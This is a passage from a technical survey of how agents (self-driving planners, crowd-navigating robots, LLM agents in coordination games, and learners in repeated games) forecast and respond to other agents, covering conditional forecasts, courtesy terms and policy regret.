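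Late forecasts might accompany bad plans without causing them, so Jeon and colleagues also changed the forecasts directly. They altered the network's internal activity so that a probe would read a different future position for another vehicle. A second probe, in a later part of the network, then read the plan for the policy's own car. In some cases they moved the other vehicle's forecast position into the car's path, to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one. The plan changed as intended in these cases:

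| Model | Forecast moved into the car's path | Wrong forecast corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

This is good evidence that the networks' plans depend on their forecasts of other vehicles. The evidence that correct forecasts repair bad plans is weaker, since they did so in only 20 of 34 attempts across the three models. The imitation policy's plan also changed route more reliably (20 of 23 cases) than it sped up (4 of 15).

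All these results concern plans that a probe decoded from the network. Jeon and colleagues did not report letting a policy with corrected forecasts keep driving in the simulator, so nobody knows whether the corrections would have prevented collisions. A plan measured on a coarse grid can improve without changing the steering enough, or soon enough, to prevent a collision.

### Language-model agents that misjudge their partners

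*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one language-model agent acts on a wrong idea of another. The agents play a small game called Cat & Dog, in which both players receive the same reward. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal, guesses correctly, and they finish with 5. Either player can instead end the game for a small reward.

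If Bob interprets the light as Alice intends with probability p, and guesses accordingly, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average. This exceeds the safe 5 from removing the wall only when p is above 0.75. If the partners share no convention, p is about one half. Signalling is then worth about zero on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many leading models signalled anyway, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then used "on" for a cat. As Bob, GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean a dog and called this the natural convention. Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

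Stronger models were not reliably better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove it, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of about 75%. In the other games, it turned the light on regardless of the animal.

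When given a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, pairs of models consistently removed the wall. Alice then had to predict only that Bob would name an animal he could see. In a repeated version of the game, however, the same instruction kept agents choosing the safe option when they could have earned more by building up a convention. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether the agents reasoned poorly about their partners or failed to notice that no convention existed.

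In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two models, each with an assigned profession, try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. They varied what each player knew about the other. When only the first player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was the word that suited the second player, who couldn't know what would suit the first. Most of the 14 models managed this in only 20–30% of games, compared with about 6% for random choices. A common mistake was for the better-informed player to choose as if its partner shared its knowledge.

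Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, succeeded nearly every time in that condition. It struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless it was instructed to consider what its partner knew. Language models therefore don't inevitably make these errors, but one model is too few to show how far the improvement extends.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on programming tasks. The two agents had to add different features to the same software, and they worked on separate copies but could message each other. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent given both features succeeded about twice as often. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate.

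Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% of them to wrong expectations about the partner. In these cases, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. They attributed another 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. By this count, bad forecasts were the main cause of fewer than half the failures, but the categories overlap, since an agent that had learned to doubt its partner's promises would have suffered less from the broken ones.

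More communication can make agents perform worse. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) describes household tasks in which one agent wrongly announced that a stage was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped working. When the agents could not talk, they kept working and finished the remaining parts of the same tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether agents' main problem is forming a correct view of a partner or acting on it. *ToMAS* (2026) cites experiments in which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on the hardest tasks that required acting on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that in pure coordination games the models that act badly also reason badly when asked directly about the decision. The distinction matters for safety because improving an agent's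 predictions will not help if the agent does not use them.

### Whether every failure comes from a poor model of others

Manheim lists two more kinds of failure. In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent feeds the victim false or selective evidence, for instance by posting fake reviews. In goal co-option, an opponent tampers directly with the system the victim runs on. Manheim claims that all five kinds are "due to models that do not fully account for other agent behavior".

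Taken literally, the claim that agents fail because their models do not fully account for other agents is almost impossible to refute. No model does, even when the agent using it succeeds. The toy models show that such failures are possible, but they do not settle whether the claim is true. In the threshold model, the agents miss each other's contributions because Manheim stipulated that they could not see them. A more useful test is whether a better model of the other agents would have prevented the failure.

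A better forecast of what others would do would have helped the two booksellers, and it would have helped the agents in the threshold model if they had also known the threshold. It would also protect a trader against fake orders, because a trader who expects others to place orders and cancel them can give those orders less weight.

Conflicts of interest often cause failures that better prediction would not prevent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish players who predict each other perfectly still defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. Communities can likewise overfish even when each knows exactly what the others will catch, if each gains by catching more itself. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways in which groups of AI agents fail, and it separates wrong assumptions about other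 agents' knowledge, goals or behaviour from conflicting incentives. Shared weaknesses among agents built on similar models are another of the six.

Direct tampering is the failure that least fits Manheim's claim. Suppose a car correctly predicts that the other driver will keep going and decides to wait, but an attacker intercepts the command and changes it to "merge". Even a perfect forecast of the attacker would not help once the attacker controls the output. An earlier forecast might have helped if the car could have refused the connection the attacker used. More often, the engineers who secure the car's computer have to make that forecast, not the car.

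## Forecasts that ignore the agent's own influence

Each of the two booksellers' programs left out how the other's price would respond to its own. A forecast can leave out the same thing and still have an excellent record. Suppose an engineer films a slip road for a month and counts how often drivers in the main lane leave room for a waiting car. The count may be exactly right for drivers whom nobody has pressed, but some will behave differently once they see the car start to merge. The part of an opponent's behaviour that changes with what the agent does is the opponent's response. The film contains no evidence about how drivers respond to merging, because the car only waited.

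The transition formula assumes that everyone moves at the same time, but a merge takes several seconds. The other driver sees the car's first metre of movement before deciding how to respond, so that response depends on the plan the car has begun to carry out.

### Two ways to evaluate a plan

Most self-driving software has worked in sequence: one module forecasts where other road users will go, and another plans a path around the forecast. This is predict-then-plan. Write C(a, b) for the cost when the car follows plan a and the others do b. Predict-then-plan chooses the plan with the lowest value of

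Σ p(b | s) × C(a, b), where the sum runs over every b.

The alternative is to make a conditional forecast, which is a separate prediction of the others' behaviour for each plan the car is considering. The car then chooses the plan with the lowest value of

Σ p(b | s, a) × C(a, b).

*Deep Structured Reactive Planning* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) compares a predict-then-plan objective with a reactive one, using the same driving model for both. In predict-then-plan, the car's plan affects how bad each of the other road users' possible actions would be, but not how likely that action is.

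Suppose merging incurs a loss of 100 if the other driver doesn't leave room, and waiting incurs a loss of 5. On one road, drivers yield 30% of the time unprompted but 98% of the time when a car edges in. A predict-then-plan car uses the unprompted rate, so it calculates an expected loss of 100 × 0.7 = 70 from merging and waits. The true expected loss from merging is 100 × 0.02 = 2. On a second road, a gap stays open 97% of the time if nobody tries to use it, but only 60% of the time once a car tries to merge. The predict-then-plan car calculates an expected loss of 3 and merges, but the average loss is 40.

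Both forecasts are correct about unprompted drivers, so more footage of waiting cars would only confirm them. On the first road, the car loses 3 each time through its mistake, and it can never lose more than 5 through overcaution, because that is all it loses by waiting. On the second road, the car loses 35 more than it would have lost by waiting. The smaller error may last longer, however, because a car that always waits never finds out what would have happened if it had edged in. On the second road, collisions would soon reveal the mistake.

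Film of cars that did merge would help, but it can also mislead. Suppose half of all drivers always let others in and half never do, and people can tell them apart, perhaps because the willing ones slow slightly. If people edge in only in front of willing drivers, every recorded attempt succeeds. A car that edged in without detecting those signs would collide half the time. The car must predict what will happen if it merges here, and a record of when people chose to merge may not be enough for that.

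### The freezing robot

In 2010, the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the overcautious error in robots moving through crowds of pedestrians, calling it the "freezing robot problem." Once a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

One explanation was uncertainty. With a simple model of walking, the area where each pedestrian might be grows with every second of the forecast, until these areas cover the floor. Several research groups therefore built more accurate models of individual pedestrians or limited the forecast uncertainty by hand. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that neither remedy can work if the crowd is dense enough. Even if the robot knew exactly which path every pedestrian would take, those paths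 would be fixed obstacles on a floor of fixed size, and uncertainty could only make them larger. Each additional pedestrian would therefore leave less free space and make the best remaining path worse.

A sparse crowd can cause the same trouble. If a few people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it goes all the way round them, although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that did not expect people to cooperate hit a wall while trying to make way for them.

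The robot in this argument has perfect knowledge only of where people will walk if it has no effect on them. If it forecast where they would walk when it moved forward, it would predict a gap opening. The argument therefore counts against forecasts that ignore the robot's influence, however accurate, but does not show that prediction itself is useless.

Trautman considered using a conditional forecast and rejected it, on the grounds that it would assume everyone gives way and so produce an "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous robot. The thesis instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everyone's paths together. The probability of a set of paths is proportional to the product of the individual forecasts and a further factor for each pair of agents at each moment:

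1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²).

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the width of the safety margin, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two agents would be in the same place and close to 1 if they are far apart. This makes sets of paths with collisions very improbable and leaves sets in which everybody shifts a little. The robot finds the most probable set and follows its own path in it. If one pedestrian keeps coming straight on, new observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around the pedestrian.

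Trautman tested the method in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the most complete version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Leaving out the robot's influence made the robot less safe as well as slower. The test used real diners, but at walking speed they had far more time to adjust than drivers do.

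### Influence and aggression

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a car deliberately influence human drivers. They modelled the human driver as an optimal planner whose preferences they had inferred from driving data. For each plan, the car predicted the human's best response, then chose the plan with the best outcome for itself given that response. They did not program particular manoeuvres, but the car merged in front of a driver to make the driver slow down, blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first. A user study suggested that people reacted as planned.

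Liu and colleagues later measured how much a car gains by anticipating other cars' responses. In dense traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the planner with conditional forecasts completed 70% of its merges and turns, compared with 46% for the version that ignored its own influence. In a second simulator based on recorded city traffic, the figures were 82% and 70%. Both versions had the same collision rates, 5% in CARLA and 3.5% in the other simulator. Other cars in CARLA braked about 10% more often around the planner with conditional forecasts, so it may have succeeded partly by making them brake. Those cars followed simple rules for avoiding hazards, which may have made them easier to push in front of than real drivers.

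Anca Dragan worked on both the 2016 study and the best-known objection to it, *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018). The paper observed that cars designed this way were starting to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first. Selfishness had done little harm while cars stayed out of everyone's way, but it matters more when a car can predict that other drivers will brake for it.

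Their reply was to change what the car minimises:

total cost = the car's own cost + λ × max(0, H − H₀).

H is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, H₀ is the same driver's cost in a comparison case, and λ is the weight the car gives to the difference. The car's total cost does not fall if its plan leaves the other driver better off than in the comparison case. Suppose that, on the road where 98% of drivers yield to a car that edges in, merging raises the other driver's cost by 4 on average and waiting does not raise it. Merging then has a total cost of 2 + 4λ, so the car waits if λ is above 0.75.

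The choice of comparison case can determine who goes first. Sun and colleagues tried three cases, in which the robot car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as it was. In one simulation, a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of the oncoming robot car. The robot car gave way under the first two cases but went first under the third, because a human who already expects it to carry on is no worse off when it does. In simulated lane changes, a larger λ made the robot car leave a bigger gap in front of the human driver, or merge behind if the human was driving fast enough.

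Human drivers seem to show some courtesy too. Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway and tested them on 53 others. The cost function with a courtesy term reproduced the human paths more closely. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that λ is hard to set well and that their car was courteous to only one driver at a time.

Courtesy changes the car's aims but not its forecasts. The car uses the same forecast to estimate the other driver's inconvenience and the risk of a collision, so if that forecast is too optimistic, the car will underestimate both.

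### Expecting everyone to give way

A planner that uses conditional forecasts treats its own plan as settled and predicts how others will adapt to it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the early influence-aware work this way, as a leader-follower game. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, warn that this can make a planner too aggressive, because it implicitly assumes that others will yield or adapt to avoid a collision, a problem called the leader-follower bias. Real drivers can see only the car's movement so far, not its plan, and they may be looking elsewhere or unwilling to give way.

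Training on recorded traffic probably encourages the bias. Collisions are rare in the recordings, so when a car cuts in, another driver nearly always makes room. A model trained on this data could easily learn to predict that other drivers will always make room.

Trautman's approach of forecasting everyone together does not necessarily solve the problem. *Driving is a Game* (2025) finds that joint planners often assume central control or full compliance, which can make them overconfident, while predict-then-plan tends to be too conservative. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, likewise associates conditional forecasts with more aggressive driving and unconditional forecasts with less aggressive driving. The merge example shows that this is only a tendency. On the road where drivers close gaps that a car tries to enter, the unconditional forecast makes the car merge, while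 an accurate conditional forecast would make it wait.

The bias therefore comes from a bad conditional forecast or from misusing a good one. If the car considers only the most likely response to merging on that road, it plans as if the gap will certainly stay open and expects a penalty of 0. If it considers both responses, weighted by their probabilities of 60% and 40%, it correctly expects a penalty of 40.

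### Testing each plan against several responses

The planner that Mustafa and colleagues presented in August 2026 keeps several responses to each plan. It repeats the following steps as the car drives:

1. The planner takes its current plan and generates many random variations of it, each a sequence of control commands for the seconds ahead.
2. For each variation, it uses SMART, one of the models that Jeon and colleagues probed, to generate several possible futures for the surrounding cars. SMART works forward in short steps, and each car's next movement depends on where all the cars have been so far, including the planner's own. To save computing time, the planner groups similar variations and generates one set of futures for each group.
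3. It weights each future by its probability according to SMART and blurs the forecast positions to allow for error. From these it calculates the probability Pᵢ of hitting each car i, and then the probability of hitting any of them, which is 1 − Π(1 − Pᵢ).
4. It adds up a cost for leaving the intended path, a cost for driving at the wrong speed and a cost for risk. The risk cost rises with the probability of a collision and jumps once that probability passes a set limit, so it combines an expected cost with something like a cap.
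5. It averages all the variations, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−S/β), where S is the variation's total cost and β controls how strongly the cheapest ones dominate. The car carries out only the first command of the result, and the planner starts again.

As with the merge across two lanes, the formula in the third step is right only if the drivers act independently once the forecast accounts for their shared situation.

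The planner also tends to favour plans that make other drivers reveal their intentions early, because a vague forecast spreads the risk of collision over more of the road.

Mustafa and colleagues compared their planner with four simpler ones in nuPlan, a simulator based on real driving logs. The simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All five planners used SMART and the same method for generating and averaging plans. The first of the simpler planners was an ordinary predict-then-plan system. The second conditioned its forecasts only on the plan it had chosen at the previous step. The third made a forecast for each new plan but kept only the most likely response from each car. The fourth kept several responses to each plan but did not update their probabilities as the plan unfolded.

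| Planner | Lane changes completed | Collisions on the slip road | Time to merge from the slip road | Collisions when turning left | Deadlocks when turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 75% | 0% | 8.3 s | 0% | 5% |
| Predict-then-plan | 37.5% | 10% | 11.5 s | 5% | 15% |
| Previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 7.8 s | 5% | 10% |
| Most likely response only | 62.5% | 20% | 7.5 s | 10% | 20% |
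| Fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 9.1 s | 10% | 30% |

Predict-then-plan was the most hesitant, as expected. It completed the fewest lane changes and took the longest to merge from the slip road, yet still collided in 10% of those merges. The three simpler planners with conditional forecasts merged sooner and collided more often. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to the planners overestimating how cooperative the approaching driver was. In the left turn, two of these three collided and deadlocked more often than predict-then-plan. Conditioning a forecast on the car's plan can evidently do more harm than good if the planner handles the uncertainty badly.

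These experiments are small, with 20 runs for each scenario. A planner that collided 14% of the time would have about one chance in 20 of completing all 20 without a collision. The lane-change figures also don't fit 20 runs, since 56.25% is nine out of 16. Because the other drivers followed a formula, the results don't show how often real people would have yielded.

### When a fixed forecast is good enough

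Conditional forecasts matter only where the car's plan affects others. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the forecast in their planner. The planner picks five broad manoeuvres, such as an early or a late lane change, forecasts how traffic would respond to each, and refines each one against the forecast for that manoeuvre.

On a set of difficult scenarios from nuPlan, the planner scored almost the same with conditional forecasts (85.35 out of 100) as without them (85.49). On 30 lane changes from interPlan, a collection of unusual and demanding scenarios, leaving out the conditioning lowered the score from 89.07 to 84.71. The car made less progress along its route but caused no additional collisions. A much cruder forecast, in which every other car keeps its current velocity, lowered the score slightly less, to 85.28, but the car came too close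 to a collision in one more scenario. In a lane change, a sophisticated forecast that ignores the car's influence may therefore be no better than a very simple one.

A conditional forecast also holds only for the plan it assumed. INTERACT penalises a refined plan for departing from the original manoeuvre, because other drivers might respond differently to it. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, progress in the difficult nuPlan scenarios rose by 4.0 points, but the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3. The refined plans exploited responses that SMART had forecast for a different movement. In the merge example, this would be like cutting in at speed because 98% of drivers yield to a car that edges in slowly.

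### Training in traffic that does not respond

A car can learn the same errors without making explicit forecasts. Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so the other cars follow their original paths whatever the learning car does. Suppose a policy learns to merge in replays from the two roads above. On the first road, 30% of the recorded drivers yield and the rest don't react when the car edges in, so the policy learns that merging has a cost of 70. On the second road, 97% of the gaps stay open because the recorded drivers don't react to the car, so the policy learns that merging has a cost of 3. Predict-then-plan assigned the same costs, and the policy makes the same mistakes in real traffic.

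In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) raise the related worry that a car trained in replayed traffic may learn to wait passively for a gap that is certain to appear because the traffic is recorded. They trained cars in replayed traffic, in simulated traffic that could react, and in an equal mixture of the two. When the car revised its plan every second, it collided in 2.24% of six-second test drives after training with replayed traffic, 2.10% with reactive traffic and 2.00% with the mixture. When it revised its plan every half second, the figures were 3.08%, 3.35% and 3.10%. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

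Reactive training had a larger effect early in each drive than the averages show. It reduced collisions by more than 23% in the first second compared with replays, but replays gave better results between the fourth and sixth seconds. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their simulated drivers became passive over longer periods, while the recorded ones stayed assertive. They also report reductions in collisions of up to 27% on one dataset and 79.5% on another, but those figures measure the benefit of exposing the car to the consequences of its own errors during training, not the benefit of reactive traffic.

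All the tests used replayed traffic, which kept the quality of the simulated drivers from affecting the scores. But replayed traffic doesn't react to the car, so a car that had learned to negotiate couldn't use that skill, and the tests may understate what reactive training achieved.

Making simulated traffic react is difficult. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) describes an attempt in which a prediction model controlled the surrounding cars and was given information about where each was heading. The cars closely followed their recorded paths instead of reacting, so the experiment compared two kinds of unresponsive traffic. Yadav and Meisen also gave each simulated car a goal from its recorded path, which may have limited how much their traffic could react. *PerlAD* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: driving performance improved notably as the share of reactive scenarios in training increased.

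*DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately uses replayed traffic, which does not react to the learning car, because its reward compares the car at every step with the path the human driver took in the same recording. If the surrounding cars reacted, the human's path might no longer suit the traffic, and the comparison could reward the wrong behaviour.

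## Learning in repeated play against opponents who adapt

After each round, many programs that learn from repeated games calculate what each of their own actions would have earned against the opponent's latest move. This is sound if the opponent would have made that move whatever the program did. In a one-off encounter on the road, the other driver's response lasts a few seconds, but an opponent who meets the agent repeatedly can respond to a single action for hundreds of rounds.

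### Two kinds of regret

Theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is the difference between what some alternative would have earned and what the learner did earn. Suppose a game lasts T rounds. In round t the agent plays aₜ, the opponent plays bₜ, and the agent earns u(aₜ, bₜ). External regret compares the agent with the best single action against the moves the opponent actually made:

external regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ), where both sums run over all the rounds.

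Policy regret lets the opponent respond to the alternative. Write bₜ(a) for the move that the opponent would have made in round t if the agent had played a in every round. Then

policy regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* because they thought external regret loses much of its meaning once opponents adapt. External regret describes a game in which the opponent reacts to the agent's original moves while the agent "somehow manages to secretly play" different ones.

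Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This is the usual test of whether an agent has learned to play well. An agent with linear regret keeps losing a fixed amount per round however long it plays.

### Tit-for-tat, round by round

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1.0, and the cooperator earns nothing. Two players using tit-for-tat start by cooperating and then keep copying each other's cooperation. The table shows what one of them earns over ten rounds, what that player would seem to earn by always defecting, and what that player would actually earn by doing so.

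| Round | Tit-for-tat | Defection against the recorded moves | Defection against the real opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 to 10, each | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 6.0 | 10.0 | 2.8 |

The opponent cooperated in all ten recorded rounds. If those moves were fixed, constant defection would earn 10, which is 4 more than the player earned, so the player's external regret is 4. But the real opponent would copy the first defection in round 2 and keep defecting, so constant defection would earn only 2.8 in total. Constant cooperation would earn 6, the same as the player earned, so the policy regret is zero.

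Over T rounds, the external regret is (1.0 − 0.6) × T = 0.4T, which grows linearly in T. Liu and colleagues use a more demanding version of policy regret that also considers alternatives that change during the game. The best of these cooperates until the last round and then defects, when the opponent can no longer respond. This gains 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts. Defecting earlier also gains 0.4, but loses at least as much in the next round.

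A learner that keeps its external regret low ends up defecting. Whenever it cooperates, defecting against the same move would have earned 0.4 more if the opponent cooperated and 0.2 more if the opponent defected. Every cooperative move therefore adds at least 0.2 to its shortfall against constant defection, so it must cooperate more and more rarely. If it defects throughout a 1,000-round game against tit-for-tat, it earns 200.8 and has no external regret. Constant cooperation would have earned 600, so its policy regret is 399.2. De Farias and Megiddo argue in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that such a program fails because it does not account for the link between the opponent's cooperation and its own.

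A learner can lower its external regret by making its situation worse. Suppose that whenever the learner takes one particular action, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the learner then does. A learner that repeats this action forever has almost no external regret, because the recorded losses are the same for all actions in every round after the first. Arora and colleagues describe such a learner as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", where the competitors are the alternative actions.

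In some games no player can keep both external regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which a player's earnings depend on its last three actions. The player earns ½ if all three are the same, 1 if the latest differs from two matching actions before it, and 0 if the previous two differ. A player who always repeats one action earns ½ per round and has no policy regret, because no other constant action would have earned more. But its external regret over T rounds is about T/2, because with its previous actions held fixed, a different action would have earned 1 in each round. A player who alternates between two actions earns almost nothing. It has almost no external regret, because every action earns 0 when the previous two differ, but its policy regret is about T/2, because repeating one action would have earned ½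 per round.

### An opponent who never forgets

Policy regret takes the opponent's response into account. In 2012 Arora and colleagues proved that for every learner there is some adaptive opponent against whom its policy regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

The proof takes an action y that the learner chooses in the first round with some probability p above zero. If the learner chooses y, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise it never imposes a loss. The learner's expected loss is p × (T − 1), whereas a player who had used a different action throughout would have lost nothing. If there are only two actions, the learner must choose one of them with probability at least ½, so the opponent can make its expected loss at least half the maximum. The learner's choices after the first round don't affect its losses, so its external regret is again zero.

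De Farias and Megiddo describe an opponent that works like a combination lock. It plays the first s rounds of a coin-matching game at random. If the player's choices in those rounds match a secret sequence, the opponent lets the player win every later round. Otherwise it keeps playing at random. If the sequence has ten choices, a player who guesses has one chance in 1,024 of matching it, and nothing in the first ten rounds reveals the sequence.

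Both opponents are contrived, since they gain nothing from their behaviour and the opponent in the proof is picked to match the learner. But people sometimes refuse to deal again with someone who has cheated them. An agent facing such a partner cannot learn by trying each action, so it needs a good forecast before its first move.

### Learning when the opponent forgets

Learning becomes possible if the opponent reacts only to the agent's last m moves, because a mistake then affects only the next m rounds. In 2012, Arora and colleagues proposed playing each chosen action for a batch of rounds longer than m and judging it by its average result. During the first few rounds of a batch, the opponent is still reacting to the previous action. After that, the results reflect its response to the new one.

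Tit-for-tat responds only to the learner's last move, so this method suits it. Suppose the learner plays in batches of ten rounds. If it defects after a batch of cooperation, it earns 1.0 once and 0.2 nine times, an average of 0.28. If it cooperates after a batch of defection, it earns nothing once and 0.6 nine times, an average of 0.54, so it correctly concludes that cooperation is better. With batches of one round, it would earn 1.0 for defecting after a cooperative move and nothing for cooperating after a defection, so it would wrongly conclude that defection is better.

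De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm is similar, but it follows whole strategies instead of single actions and lengthens the trials as the game goes on. It counts only what each strategy earned while in use. De Farias and Megiddo require the opponent to be "flexible", meaning that a strategy's average result settles to the same value whatever happened before the trial. The combination-lock opponent does not meet this requirement.

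Neither method needs a forecast of the opponent's next move, but both rely on the prediction that the opponent will eventually forget. The batches also make learning slower. If an ordinary algorithm has external regret R(J) after J rounds, batches of τ rounds give a policy regret of at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the ordinary regret, with each batch counted as one long round. The second accounts for the m rounds at the start of each batch when the opponent is still reacting to the old action, and the third accounts for an incomplete batch at the end. Good algorithms have R(J) close to √J, so the first term is about √(Tτ). Longer batches raise the first term and lower the second. The two balance when τ is about T^(1/3), which makes each about T^(2/3).

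*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that this slower rate is largely unavoidable. The table gives the best achievable growth in regret, ignoring constants and logarithms, for learners who see after each round what every action would have earned and for those who see only their own result.

| Opponent | Learner sees every action's result | Learner sees only its own result | Over a million rounds |
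|---|---|---|---|
| Does not respond | √T | √T | 1,000 |
| Does not respond, but each change of action costs 1 | √T | T^(2/3) | 1,000 or 10,000 |
| Remembers a fixed number of moves, at least two | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Has no restrictions | T | T | 1,000,000 |

In the proof for a learner that sees only its own result and loses 1 each time it changes action, the extra regret comes from the switching needed to compare actions. The proof uses two actions whose losses drift up and down together at random, with one always better by 0.01 over a million rounds. A learner that stays with one action sees only the drift, so it has to switch to find out which is better. It needs about 10,000 switches to be sure, and these add 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it cannot tell the actions apart and loses about an extra 0.01 per round, which also adds up to thousands.

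Even sublinear regret is a weak safety guarantee. The usual theory scales losses so that the largest is about 1. If the largest loss is a collision, a regret of 10,000 over a million rounds could mean 10,000 more collisions than the best fixed action would have caused. The guarantee also limits only total regret, so the worst losses may come early, while the learner is still finding out how the opponent responds.

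### Comparing the learner with better strategies

A single action is a weak benchmark. Liu and colleagues instead compare the learner with strategies that can react to the game's history and change during play. They prove that regret can be sublinear only if both these strategies and the opponent are restricted.

If the comparison strategy can change freely from round to round, no learner can be guaranteed to do nearly as well. Suppose the opponent hides a coin and the learner guesses which side is up. The opponent always chooses the side that the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time, while a strategy picked in hindsight could be right every time. Requiring the strategy to stay the same does not help if it can depend on the full history of play, because it could then use the number of rounds played to set a different guess for each round.

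The opponent's memory must also be limited. Liu and colleagues add two opening moves to the opponent's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After one opening, the opponent copies the learner's first move forever, and after the other, it plays the opposite of that move forever. The opponent picks the opening that is more likely to lead to permanent defection, so the learner faces that outcome with probability at least one half. When it does, the other first move would have led to permanent cooperation.

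This opponent needs to look back only one round, because repeating its own move preserves the information. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of past rounds to fade. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

Their simplest efficient algorithm requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game, which rules out tit-for-tat and any other strong reaction. The learner's past moves can then change an opponent's probability of cooperating by at most about 0.07. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating lowers the learner's immediate payoff by at least 0.2. A rise of 0.07 in the probability that the opponent cooperates next time is worth at most about 0.05, so the learner should still defect.

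Another of their algorithms allows the opponent to react more strongly, provided it remembers a fixed number of rounds, sometimes acts at random and changes its strategy slowly. A tit-for-tat player who made occasional random moves would qualify. But both algorithms use the opponent's full strategy from earlier rounds, including how it would have reacted to histories that never occurred. In practice, the learner would have to estimate most of that from the moves it saw.

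Liu and colleagues tested the simpler algorithm in a repeated Stag Hunt. Each player earns 1.0 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare earns 0.8 and the other 0.1. In a single round, hunting stag therefore earns more on average only if the partner also hunts stag with probability above two thirds. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times for 100,000 learning steps each, with random starting strategies, a learning rate of 0.01 and memories of one, two or three rounds.

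Both players minimised a simplified form of regret, calculated from what would have happened if a player had departed from its strategy in just one round. Liu and colleagues report that this led the players to hunt the stag together more often. Both players were copies of the same learner, and a partner that learned differently might not have joined the hunt.

### Games with many states and hidden information

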